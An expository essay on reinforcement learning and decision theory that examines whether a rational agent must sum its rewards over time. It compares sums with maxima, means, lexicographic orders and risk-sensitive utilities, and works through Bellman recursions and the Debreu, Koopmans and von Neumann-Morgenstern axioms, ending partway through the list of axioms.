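# Must a Rational Agent Sum Its Rewards Over Time? Sums, Maxima, Lexical Orders and Judgements of Whole Sequences

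## What does it mean to sum rewards, and what else could an agent do?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn to act well from numerical feedback. After each action the system receives a number called a reward, so a run of many steps produces a list of rewards. Comparing two runs requires an aggregation rule, which is a way of evaluating each list as a whole. Researchers in reinforcement learning almost always add the rewards up, usually giving later ones less weight, and economists often treat a person's satisfactions over time the same way. An agent could instead go by its best reward, its worst, or the average. It could also rank some rewards so far above others that no amount of the lesser kind makes up for a loss of the greater.

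### The basic vocabulary

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook on reinforcement learning, defines the terms that most of the field uses. The agent is whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step the agent is in some state, which describes its present situation, and it picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, always a single number, and enters a new state.

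One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3.

An agent's history, or trajectory, is the full record of what it has observed and done up to some point. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation, for instance "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of choice over time in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next. Sutton and Barto point out that this is a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot's motor wore out with use, the state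 would have to include the amount of wear.

That leaves the goal. The agent tries to maximise what Sutton and Barto call the return, and their definition is surprisingly loose: "some specific function of the reward sequence". Only in the next sentence do they add that in the simplest case the function is a sum. By custom "return" with no qualifier has come to mean the sum, and other rules need a longer name, such as "maximum-reward return". The usual version includes a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

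$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps after the first reward counts as 8.1. With γ = 1, the formula is a plain sum. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the total stays finite even when the steps never end.

### Adding over outcomes and adding over time

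A policy does not settle which history will happen. The can-collecting robot may search on a low battery and get away with it, or it may not. So anyone who wants to score a policy needs a second addition on top of the one inside the return:

$$\sum_{h} P(h)\,\Big[\,r_1(h) + \gamma r_2(h) + \gamma^2 r_3(h) + \cdots\Big]$$

The outer sum accounts for uncertainty by weighting each history $h$ that could occur by its probability $P(h)$, though only one of these histories will occur. The inner sum adds up rewards over time, taking the reward at each step of a single history, and the agent receives all of these rewards if that history occurs.

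Summing rewards over time is easy to confuse with averaging over chance outcomes, partly because the order of the two operations doesn't affect the result. For example, if a coin toss decides whether the rewards are (0, 10) or (10, 0), the expected reward at each step is 5, and the sum of the expected rewards is 10. Each history also sums to 10, so the expected sum is 10 too. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2025) describes maximising "the sum of expected rewards" as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility. That statement is correct, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the principle requires adding rewards over time as well as averaging over outcomes. The order does matter when the maximum replaces the sum over time. The larger of the two expected rewards is 5, but the expected value of the larger reward is 10, because each result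 of the toss contains a 10.

The case for the outer sum is strong. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if someone's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, then there is a number for each outcome, its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem does not restrict what an outcome is. It can be a cash prize, and it can just as well be an entire history. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, make this explicit: the theorem applies to whole trajectories with no additional assumptions. The value of a policy is then

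$$\sum_{h} P(h)\,u(h),$$

where $u(h)$ is the utility of the history. It may equal the sum of the rewards in $h$. It may equal the largest of them, or it may come from a judgement of the whole that never scored the steps. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, likewise start from preferences over histories, and they need a further axiom before utility becomes a sum of rewards that each depend only on the latest step.

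In *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (Megiddo, 2023), a person chooses at each of two stages between 400 dollars for certain and a coin toss for 1,000 dollars or nothing. The utility of total winnings $x$ is $\ln(1+x)$, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If there were only one choice, the person would take the sure 400, which has a utility of 5.99, against an expected 3.45 for the toss. After winning 400 at the first stage, the person would still take the sure payment, which adds 0.692, while the toss adds 0.625 on average. But after winning 1,000 at the first stage, the person would choose the toss, because it adds 0.346 on average and the sure payment adds only 0.336.

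The bet and the odds are the same in both cases, and only the past differs. Each choice maximises expected utility, but adding fixed utilities for each stage could not produce this pattern, because someone who adds stage by stage makes the same second choice whatever came first. Megiddo's conclusion that utility "cannot be additive" is too strong, since the axioms permit a sum over time even though they don't require one. He notes himself that when utility is linear in cash, the value of the second payment does not depend on the first, so adding works.

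*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) examines where in the calculation the utility function should go when an agent receives several kinds of reward at once. A company that processes thousands of videos may care about the utility of its average outcome. A patient who will undergo a treatment once cares about the average utility of the possible outcomes. For a car that hits things, the utility function should apply at each step, because many light knocks are not equivalent to one violent crash. The three placements lead to the same policy if utility is linear, but can lead to different policies otherwise.

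A planner can add up doses over time and still not maximise the expected utility of a history. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two workers takes a whole month's dose of some toxin. On average the workers share the dose evenly, so a planner who scores the average outcome will think the toss fair and prefer it to choosing either worker outright, even if choosing one is as bad as choosing the other. A planner who maximised expected utility would not have this preference, because a toss between two equally bad histories is as bad as either one.

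An agent can keep the outer sum, which averages over possible runs, and replace the inner sum over rewards with another rule. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, write the goal as the expected value of $\sigma(r_1, \ldots, r_H)$, where σ can be any known rule for combining the rewards from $H$ steps. σ could be the sum, or it could be the product of rewards that are each 0 or 1, which gives a run a value of 1 only if every step succeeds. A run with nine successes and one failure would score 0 under the product and 9 under the sum.

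The rule for combining rewards also affects how hard the agent's task is. Ren and Xie study learning from a fixed set of recorded runs, each with just one overall score. For the sum, under standard assumptions, the number of runs needed grows as the fourth power of the number of steps, $H$. For the all-success rule, they prove that it can grow as $2^H$, which is around a billion for thirty steps. This gives engineers a reason to like the sum, but it has no bearing on whether an agent that cares about unbroken success is irrational.

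### Three paths, several verdicts

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example that doesn't involve chance. An agent can follow one of three paths, and it knows in advance that their rewards are (1, 3, 5), (4, 4) and (0, 6). The table includes the rules that Tang and colleagues compare, plus one based only on the first reward.

| Rule | (1, 3, 5) | (4, 4) | (0, 6) | Path chosen |
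|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | 8 | 6 | (1, 3, 5) |
| Mean | 3 | 4 | 3 | (4, 4) |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | 0 | (4, 4) |
| Maximum | 5 | 4 | 6 | (0, 6) |
| First entry | 1 | 4 | 0 | (4, 4) |

Each path is best under some rule. With discounting, the sum in the top row is highest for (1, 3, 5) only when the discount factor γ is above roughly 0.88. Below that, (4, 4) has the highest discounted sum because the 5 arrives too late. No discount factor between 0 and 1 gives (0, 6) the highest sum.

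The sum and the mean disagree here because the paths differ in length. They always rank paths of equal length the same way. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a reward scheme for training computer-operating agents that scores each step of an attempt against a rubric. It averages the scores instead of summing them, so that an agent gains nothing extra by taking more steps. In other tasks, the designer wants length to matter. Sutton and Barto mention the common practice of giving a maze-running agent −1 for every step before it escapes. Summing these rewards teaches the agent to escape quickly, but averaging them teaches it nothing, because the average is −1 however many steps it takes.

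A defender of the sum could accommodate a preference for the path (0, 6) by rescaling the rewards before adding them, but no rescaling reproduces the maximum in general. Squaring the rewards changes the totals to 35, 32 and 36, which puts (0, 6) first. But it also puts (5, 5), at 50, ahead of (0, 6), while an agent that cares only about its best reward prefers (0, 6). Such an agent also finds (0, 6) and (6, 6) equally good. For sums of rescaled rewards to agree, the rescaled 0 must equal the rescaled 6. The same argument works for any other pair of numbers, so every reward would get the same value and every path of a given length would tie.

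There is a way round this that works for any utility function over histories. Bowling and colleagues note that one can define the reward at each step as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. If utility is the largest reward so far, starting from zero, the path (4, 4) earns 4 and then 0, because the second 4 doesn't raise the maximum. The path (1, 3, 5) earns 1, 2 and 2. The totals are 4 and 5, which match the maxima of the two paths, and (0, 6) still totals 6. However, the reward now depends on what happened earlier. An agent that goes by the maximum need only remember the best reward so far, but in general the calculation may require the complete history. So if rewards may depend on the entire past, "the agent sums its rewards" is true of every agent that maximises expected utility and carries very little information. It becomes a substantive claim when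 each reward has to be a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step.

The last row of the table is the beginning of a lexicographic order, which compares lists the way a dictionary orders words. Later entries matter only when all the earlier ones are tied. For example, (4, 4) ranks above (4, 3, 1000) because the first entries are equal and its second entry is higher, so the 1,000 has no effect. In the table, the first entry equals the minimum because each path starts with its lowest reward. If (1, 3, 5) is reversed to (5, 3, 1), the two rules disagree. An agent that goes by the first entry switches to the reversed path, while one that goes by the minimum stays with (4, 4).

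A myopic agent with γ = 0 resembles the lexicographic one, except that it cannot break ties. Any γ above 0 lets a large enough later reward outweigh the first, which a lexicographic order never allows. Ranking rewards by when they arrive is strange, but a lexicographic order is more natural when the entries stand for different concerns, such as injuries first and cost second. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for MDPs with lexicographic preferences.

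The agents in the table all face the same paths and know the same numbers. None has miscalculated, and none has misjudged a risk, since no chance is involved. Does rationality require one of these rules, or is the choice of rule part of what an agent wants? If rationality requires the sum, an agent that takes (0, 6) for its single 6 is making a mistake, like someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. A designer who builds in the sum is then only making the agent coherent. If the rule is instead part of what the agent wants, the designer has given it a preference about how good and bad moments trade off over time, quite possibly without noticing.

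## Why was the sum adopted?

Economists added up satisfactions over time long before learning machines existed, and engineers later adopted much the same formula. In both fields, the people who introduced the sum wanted something they could calculate with to solve a particular problem, and none of them argued that a rational agent has to add.

### Saving and spending

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) how much of its income a nation should save. To answer, he had to compare enjoyment now with enjoyment later, so he assumed that one can work out the enjoyments and sacrifices of each period separately and then add them. He listed this among his simplifying assumptions and gave no argument for it. But he firmly believed that discounting later enjoyments was ethically indefensible.

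The usual reference for the discounted sum is Paul Samuelson's *A Note on Measurement of Utility* (1937). *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) argues that Samuelson's aim was to measure how much satisfaction a person gets from extra income. Ordinary purchases reveal only the order of a person's preferences, which any numbers in the same order describe equally well. Samuelson therefore turned to spending over time, where people have to weigh amounts of satisfaction against each other.

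In his thought experiment a person receives a sum of money, spends it over a period of length $b$, and earns interest at rate $r$ on whatever is left. Samuelson supposed that the person maximises

$$J = \int_0^b U(x(t))\,e^{-\pi t}\,dt,$$

where $x(t)$ is the rate of spending at time $t$, $U$ is the satisfaction it brings, and $\pi$ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. This is the discounted return in continuous time, with $e^{-\pi}$ in the role of γ. Under the best plan, the person can't gain by moving a dollar from one date to another, which means that

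$$U'(x(t)) = \lambda\, e^{(\pi - r)t}$$

for some constant λ. An observer who knows the two rates can now read the value of extra income off the spending record. Suppose that interest is 5%, the discount rate is 2%, and the person spends at a rate of 100 at the start and 130 ten years later. Then an extra dollar at 130 is worth $e^{-0.3}$, or about 74%, of an extra dollar at 100. The discount rate is observable too, since it equals the interest rate at which the person spends evenly.

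The method works only because the person maximises a sum. As with the squared rewards in the previous section, changing the numbers can change which path has the largest sum, even if their order stays the same. The person's choices therefore reveal more about $U$ than the order of its values.

Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that anyone maximises such an integral, and he wrote that the limitations of the analysis "almost certainly vitiate it even from a theoretical point of view". He was bothered partly by the implication that satisfaction at each instant depends only on consumption at that instant. He made the discount rate constant "for simplicity". At the end of the paper he disavowed any connection between this utility and welfare, so he wasn't offering the formula as advice on how to live or govern. Even so, as Fievet points out, he treated additivity as an axiom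 that no observation could refute. She disagrees, because one can test whether the value of a first course depends on there being a second.

### Machines, catalogues of states and goals

Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming in the 1950s to solve multi-step problems by working backwards from the end. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the Markov decision process in Bellman's 1957 study arose "in connection with an equipment replacement problem". A firm deciding when to scrap an old machine has costs and revenues in dollars, so adding them up is ordinary bookkeeping. Ronald Howard's 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* gave another method, policy iteration, which alternates between calculating a policy's value and improving the policy. Howard also dealt with earnings, both discounted and averaged per step.

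Reinforcement learning researchers adopted this framework from earlier work. According to Pitis, their motive "has historically been a practical one". He gives two examples: Sutton and Barto's remark that the framework allows "precise theoretical statements", and Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 claim that rewards provide "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of a task". These are good reasons for a researcher to use the framework, but they don't bear on what an agent ought to want.

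Richard Sutton went further in the early 2000s with the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In the textbook, he and Barto support the idea mainly with experience. They argue that rewards have proved flexible in practice, even though they might seem a limited way to express goals, and give examples such as the can-collecting robot. The hypothesis therefore came decades after the methods and was a generalisation from their success. In 2019 Pitis knew of no study, his own included, that derived the MDP directly from axioms as a model of rationality in general. Bowling and colleagues' work on the hypothesis came later.

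### Three things that make the sum easy

The convenience was considerable, and it comes from three properties of addition. One is that an agent can compute the sum recursively. For the path (1, 3, 5) without a discount, the return from the last step is 5, the return from the step before is 3 + 5 = 8, and the return from the start is 1 + 8 = 9. If $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, then

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, G_{t+1}.$$

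A single number holds everything the agent needs to know about the future.

Addition is also monotonic, meaning that raising the future return $G_{t+1}$ raises $G_t$ whatever $r_t$ is, as long as γ is above zero. The agent can therefore choose the best continuation from a state before knowing how it will reach that state.

Finally, expectation passes through addition:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}] = \mathbb{E}[r_t] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[G_{t+1}].$$

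When chance is involved, the agent needs only the average future return and can ignore how widely the possible returns spread around it.

These properties together give the Bellman equation. Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected return from state $s$, let $r(s,a)$ be the average reward for taking action $a$ there, and let $P(s'|s,a)$ be the probability that the next state is $s'$. Then

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

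The return can be written recursively as the next reward plus the rest. Because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, the single number $V(s')$ can stand in for all the returns that might follow from $s'$. We can also assume that the agent acts as well as possible from $s'$ onwards, since a worse continuation could never improve the total.

Working backwards takes far less computation than checking every sequence of actions. A task with 20 steps and 3 actions at each step has $3^{20}$ possible sequences, about 3.5 billion. If the task has 10 states, an agent that works backwards makes 600 evaluations, one for each action in each state at each step.

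A task that never ends has no last step to work backwards from. The agent can instead guess $V$ for every state, put the guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, use the results as new guesses, and repeat. Suppose no guess is wrong by more than 10. The right-hand side multiplies the guesses by γ, and neither averaging them nor picking the best action can increase the largest error. With γ = 0.9, the new guesses are wrong by at most 9. After 22 rounds, the largest possible error is less than a tenth of its original size. With γ = 0.99, this takes 230 rounds.

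Without a discount, this guarantee no longer holds. If an agent stays in one state forever and always receives a reward of 0, the equation becomes $V = 0 + V$, which every number satisfies. If the reward is always 1, the equation becomes $V = 1 + V$, which has no solution.

A constant discount also lets one fixed policy be optimal in an endless task. After fifty steps, all the remaining rewards carry an extra factor of $\gamma^{50}$ in the original total. Multiplying every option's value by the same positive number doesn't change which is best, so the best action depends on the state and not on the time step. (With a deadline, it also depends on the time left, since a robot with one step left has no reason to recharge.) Samuelson noticed the same feature in his consumer, who makes the same spending decisions whether he plans afresh at each moment or fixes the whole plan at the start.

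### Recursion without the sum

Addition isn't the only operation that an agent can carry out one reward at a time. Tang and colleagues define a general recursion with three ingredients: a starting value for the empty list, an update written ▷ that combines a reward with a summary of everything after it, and a final step that turns the summary into a verdict. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{agg}[\,] = \mathrm{init}, \qquad \mathrm{agg}[r_t, r_{t+1}, \ldots] = r_t \rhd \mathrm{agg}[r_{t+1}, \ldots], \qquad \text{value} = \mathrm{post}(\mathrm{agg}).$$

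The discounted sum starts from 0 and updates with $r + \gamma \tau$, where τ is the summary so far, and its final step leaves the summary unchanged. The discounted maximum starts from minus infinity and updates with $\max(r, \gamma\tau)$.

To calculate the mean, the agent has to carry back two numbers, a count and a total, and divide the total by the count at the end. For the variance, it also needs the total of the squared rewards. The path (1, 3, 5) has a count of 3, a total of 9 and a total of squares of 35, so its variance is 35/3 − 3², or about 2.7. The "top-k" rule scores a path by its k-th largest reward, so its summary is a list of the k largest rewards. The scheme doesn't cover the median, because no summary of fixed size is enough to calculate it.

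With any of these rules, the recursion correctly evaluates a given policy when no chance is involved. Finding the best policy or handling chance depends on the other two properties, and the rules differ in which of these they have.

| Rule | Summary the agent carries back | Does a better future always make the total better? | Does expectation pass through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | One number | Yes | Yes |
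| Discounted maximum | One number | It never hurts but may not help | No |
| Mean | Count and total | Only among futures of equal length | Only if the length is fixed |
| Variance (lower is better) | Count, total and total of squares | No | No |
| k-th largest, for k of 2 or more | The k largest rewards | No | No |

Small examples show how monotonicity fails. An agent that ranks futures by their mean reward prefers (6) to (5, 5, 5). If a reward of 0 comes before each, the means become 3 and 3.75, and the agent prefers the longer future. An agent that wants low variance prefers (5, 5) to (0, 2), but after an initial 0 the variances are about 5.6 and 0.9, so its preference reverses. An agent that ranks futures by their second-largest reward prefers (3, 3) to (10, 1), but after an initial 9 the second-largest rewards are 3 and 9, so its preference also reverses.

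Tang and colleagues prove a version of the Bellman equation for optimal policies under any recursive rule, but they define an optimal policy as one that is best from every state at once. The example with the mean has no such policy, so the theorem is correct but does not apply to any policy there. An agent that starts at the fork should take the single 6, while an agent that starts one step earlier, and receives a 0 before the fork, should plan to take the three 5s.

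The discounted maximum works better. A better future can never lower it, so working backwards finds a best path when the agent knows what each action will lead to. Repeated updating also converges, because each update either shrinks an error in the summary by a factor of γ or, when the current reward is the larger one, removes it. Without the discount, this guarantee is lost, as it is for the sum. For example, if an agent gets a reward of 1 forever, the equation is $m = \max(1, m)$, which every number from 1 upwards solves.

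The discounted sum is the only rule in the table whose expected value can always be calculated from the expected reward at each step. Take the earlier coin toss between (0, 10) and (10, 0). The variance within each history is 25, but the expected rewards at the two steps are 5 and 5, and their variance is 0. The second-largest reward is 0 in both histories, while the second-largest expected reward is 5. The mean can be calculated from expected rewards if every history has the same length. But if a coin decides between one reward of 6 and three rewards of 0, the expected mean is 3, while dividing the expected total by the expected length gives 1.5.

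Tang and colleagues suggest carrying back the whole probability distribution of the summary, and they show that the recursion for evaluating a policy then still holds. They leave open when repeated updating converges. In their experiments with policies that act partly at random, the algorithm in effect applies the rule to the expected rewards. They defend this as a reasonable goal in its own right, though it differs from maximizing the rule's expected value.

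Their most practical test concerns investment. The Sharpe ratio divides an investment's average return by its standard deviation, so it is higher when gains are steady, and no ordinary sum of rewards can express it. In a simulation with 11 sectors of the American stock market between 2006 and 2021, their method reached an average ratio of 1.12, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods. The standard deviations across the five training seeds ranged from 0.79 to 1.22, so the ranking is only suggestive. In another experiment, they trained a simulated lunar lander on the discounted sum minus the variance. The lander stayed in the air until the run ended, because landing and crashing both bring large rewards that raise the variance. The recursion worked for this objective, but the objective was a poor choice for training a craft to land.

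### Keeping the total and changing the attitude to risk

A designer may be happy to add rewards over time but not want the agent to maximise the average total. A cautious investor, for example, would accept a lower average to avoid the worst results. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) ask which goals of this kind an agent can optimise exactly by working backwards.

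They give the agent every advantage. In each state it knows the full probability distribution of the total reward still to come, and it picks the action whose distribution it ranks highest. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discount, and rankings that respond continuously to small changes in the distribution. Under these conditions, they prove, the procedure finds the best policy in every MDP only if the agent ranks distributions by their mean or by an exponential utility,

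$$U_\lambda(Z) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda Z}\big],$$

or by something that puts them in the same order. Here $Z$ is the total reward, and λ sets the attitude to risk. A negative λ makes the agent cautious and a positive one makes it seek risk. As λ approaches 0 the formula approaches the mean. If the total follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the formula gives μ + λσ²/2, so a cautious agent subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance.

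The proof relies on two things that an agent ignores when it works backwards. Suppose that chance may bring the agent either to a state where it chooses between prospects A and B or to one where it faces prospect C. The agent chooses between A and B without considering C. This is safe only if mixing both with C never reverses its preference, which is the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Given continuity, the agent then maximises the expected value of some function $f$ of the total.

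When choosing between A and B, the agent also ignores any reward $c$ it has already earned. This is safe only if adding $c$ to every outcome never reverses the preference, a condition that Marthe and colleagues call the translation property. Megiddo's gambler violates it by switching from the sure 400 dollars to the coin toss after a large enough win.

An exponential utility never produces such a switch. With λ = −0.001, an even chance of 1,000 dollars or nothing is worth about 380 dollars, so the gambler takes the sure 400. After winning 1,000, the gambler compares about 1,380 with 1,400 and still takes the sure 400, because the gap is unchanged.

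A short calculation shows that no other curved utility has this property. Let $\varphi(h)$ be the sure gain that is exactly as good as an even chance of $h$ or nothing. If past earnings $x$ never matter, then for every $x$

$$\tfrac{1}{2} f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2} f(x+h) = f\big(x + \varphi(h)\big).$$

Differentiating twice with respect to $h$ and then setting $h = 0$ gives

$$f''(x) = 4\varphi''(0)\, f'(x).$$

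If $\varphi''(0)$ is zero, $f$ is a straight line and the agent maximises the mean. Otherwise $f$ is an exponential.

Ronald Howard and James Matheson had published the matching recursion in 1972. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and acting optimally afterwards, with $Q = 0$ after the last step. Then

$$Q_t(s,a) = U_\lambda\big(r_t(s,a)\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \sum_{s'} P_t(s'|s,a)\, \exp\!\Big(\lambda \max_{a'} Q_{t+1}(s',a')\Big).$$

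The first term equals the reward if the reward is certain. The second replaces the plain average in the Bellman equation with an exponential one. The agent can still separate the current reward from the future because $e^{\lambda(r+Z')} = e^{\lambda r}e^{\lambda Z'}$, where $Z'$ is the total reward after the current step. Suppose an action gives a certain reward of 100 and then leads, with equal chances, to a state worth 1,000 or a state worth 0. With λ = −0.001, the action's value is 100 + 380 = 480, compared with 600 under the ordinary Bellman equation.

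The theorem rules out some popular measures of risk, including conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. An agent can approximate it by storing a fixed number of points from each distribution. Marthe and colleagues prove that the error in evaluating a policy this way grows at most with the square of the number of steps. They also note that algorithms designed to optimize such measures sometimes reach a better average return in practice, or learn faster, even though they aren't guaranteed to find the best policy by those measures.

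Evaluating a policy is easier than finding the best one. For a fixed policy, a recursion can calculate the variance of the total reward exactly if it tracks the mean of the total and the mean of its square. But working backwards and choosing the action with the lowest variance at each step may not produce the policy with the lowest variance overall.

The theorem covers only functions of a summed return. The largest reward in a history is not such a function, because (4, 4) and (0, 8) both sum to 8 but have maxima of 4 and 8. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that backward planning works only for agents that sum their rewards. The discounted maximum is a counterexample, since an agent can optimise it by planning backwards when the environment is deterministic.

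Discounting narrows the list further, because only the mean then lets an agent both plan backwards and follow a single fixed policy. When each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a risk coefficient of λ today becomes λγ for the return from the next step and λγ² for the one after. Marthe and colleagues explain that an agent can still plan backwards by using a different exponential utility at each step, but it loses the single fixed policy that makes discounting attractive.

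The theorem also assumes that the agent plans on the original states of the problem. If the agent includes its total so far in the state, it can optimise other utilities too, though Marthe and colleagues say the resulting algorithms need much more computation. Megiddo's gambler, for example, would only have to remember the winnings. The translation property is therefore a condition for planning efficiently, and an agent with enough memory can do without it. Tjalling Koopmans, who gave the first axioms for the discounted sum in 1960, had imposed a similar condition on the preferences themselves.

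## Which assumptions leave the sum as the only option?

Koopmans, in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), and Gerard Debreu, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, reprinted in 1983), published results that single out the sum for an agent that knows exactly what rewards it will get. Gambles need separate axioms, because two agents can rank every list of rewards the same way and still make different bets.

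### Choices without chance

The main condition in both results is separability across time, meaning that preferences about some periods do not depend on what happens in the others. If an agent prefers (0, 5, 0) to (2, 2, 0), it must also prefer (0, 5, 2) to (2, 2, 2), because both sequences in each pair have the same third reward. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025), which restates the theorem for bundles of goods, requires separability for every group of entries, adjacent or not.

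Suppose that an agent can rank all lists of a given length, that its preferences are separable and continuous, and that at least three periods matter to it. Continuity here means that a strict preference survives any small enough change to the rewards. Debreu proved that there are then functions $f_1, \ldots, f_n$, one for each period, such that the agent always prefers the list with the higher value of

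$$f_1(r_1) + f_2(r_2) + \cdots + f_n(r_n).$$

It may seem odd that the theorem needs three periods. Consider a rule that scores a list of two rewards by their sum plus the smaller of the two. Raising either reward always raises the score, so the rule is separable. It ranks (0, 3) and (1, 1) equally, at 3, and also (1, 5) and (2, 3), at 7. If a sum matched the rule, then

$$f_1(0) + f_2(3) = f_1(1) + f_2(1), \qquad f_1(1) + f_2(5) = f_1(2) + f_2(3).$$

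Adding the two equations and cancelling gives $f_1(0) + f_2(5) = f_1(2) + f_2(1)$, so (0, 5) and (2, 1) should tie, but their scores are 5 and 4.

With a third period, separability alone forces that tie. Let $k$ be the third reward for which moving from 0 to $k$ is exactly as good as raising the second reward from 1 to 3. Writing ∼ for "equally good", we have

$$(0, 1, k) \sim (0, 3, 0) \sim (1, 1, 0),$$

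so raising the first reward from 0 to 1 is also worth $k$. Then

$$(0, 5, k) \sim (1, 5, 0) \sim (2, 3, 0) \sim (2, 1, k).$$

Both ends contain the same $k$, which the agent can ignore, so (0, 5) and (2, 1) tie. The argument uses the third period to measure the other two. It doesn't apply to the rule that adds the smallest entry to the sum, but only because that rule violates separability. With three periods, the rule ranks (0, 5, 0) above (2, 2, 0), by 5 to 4, but (2, 2, 2) above (0, 5, 2), by 8 to 7. For lists of two, one has to assume the tie. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* calls this assumption the Thomsen condition.

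Debreu himself used geometry. If we plot the first reward against the second, we get three families of curves: the vertical lines, the horizontal lines, and the curves that join equally good points. He asked when we can stretch the picture so that each family becomes a set of parallel straight lines. If we can, the stretched axes are $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the utility is their sum.

An agent that ranks reward sequences by their largest reward violates separability. It prefers (5, 0, 0) to (3, 3, 0) but finds (5, 0, 10) and (3, 3, 10) equally good. A lexicographic order satisfies separability but violates continuity.

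### Where the discount comes from

Debreu's sum can have a completely different function for each period, so it permits an agent that likes a reward on odd days and dislikes it on even ones. Koopmans studied endless sequences and ruled this out with a condition called stationarity. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give the cleanest version of his result, which has two central conditions:

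- Trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on anything that happens later.
- If two sequences begin with the same reward, deleting it and moving everything else one step earlier does not change which sequence the agent prefers.

The second is stationarity. It lets Bleichrodt and colleagues get by with separability for the first two periods only, because deleting shared opening rewards brings any later pair of periods to the front. They add some technical conditions, including that the first period matters and that the sufficiently distant future has little influence. The agent must then rank sequences by

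$$u(r_1) + \gamma u(r_2) + \gamma^2 u(r_3) + \cdots$$

with a single γ between 0 and 1.

Once we have a sum, stationarity makes γ constant. Among sequences that share a first reward, the agent's ranking depends on $f_2(r_2) + f_3(r_3) + \cdots$. By stationarity, moving these rewards one step earlier must preserve the ranking, so $f_1(r_2) + f_2(r_3) + \cdots$ gives the same one. Two sums that always give the same ranking can differ only by a scale factor and a constant. If the factor is γ, then apart from constants $f_2 = \gamma f_1$, $f_3 = \gamma f_2$, and so on.

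Discounting therefore follows from the axioms, whereas Samuelson had assumed it and Ramsey had condemned it. Koopmans's stated aim was to show that simple postulates about an infinite future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of sequences. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that his original argument never specified which sequences the agent compares, and that his axioms unintentionally implied that utility is bounded. They repair the argument by restricting the theorem to sequences whose discounted sum is finite, which they identify from preferences alone.

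Neither theorem implies that an agent adds the rewards it was given. Each provides a way to rescale the rewards so that adding works, and this covers some rules that don't look like sums at all. An agent that multiplies positive rewards is an example, since

$$\log(r_1 r_2 r_3) = \log r_1 + \log r_2 + \log r_3.$$

The product ranks (5, 5) above (2, 8), by 25 to 16, and the sum of logarithms gives the same ranking, by 3.22 to 2.77. If the options involve no chance, an agent's choices can't reveal whether it uses the product or the sum of logarithms.

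A gamble can distinguish an agent that maximises the expected product of its rewards from one that maximises the expected sum of their logarithms. Suppose each agent can have (4, 4) for certain or toss a fair coin for (1, 1) or (6, 6). The first agent will gamble, because the expected product is 18.5 for the toss and 16 for the sure option. The second will take the sure option, because its expected sum of logarithms is 2.77, compared with 1.79 for the toss.

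### The axioms for gambles

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply to gambles between outcomes, and an outcome can be a whole history. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be gambles, and let $pA + (1-p)C$ be the gamble that leads to $A$ with probability $p$ and to $C$ otherwise.

- Completeness: for any $A$ and $B$, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ is at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
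- Independence: $A$ is at least as good as $B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C$ is at least as good as $pB + (1-p)C$, for every $C$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ is at least as good as $C$, then for some $p$ the mixture $pA + (1-p)C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

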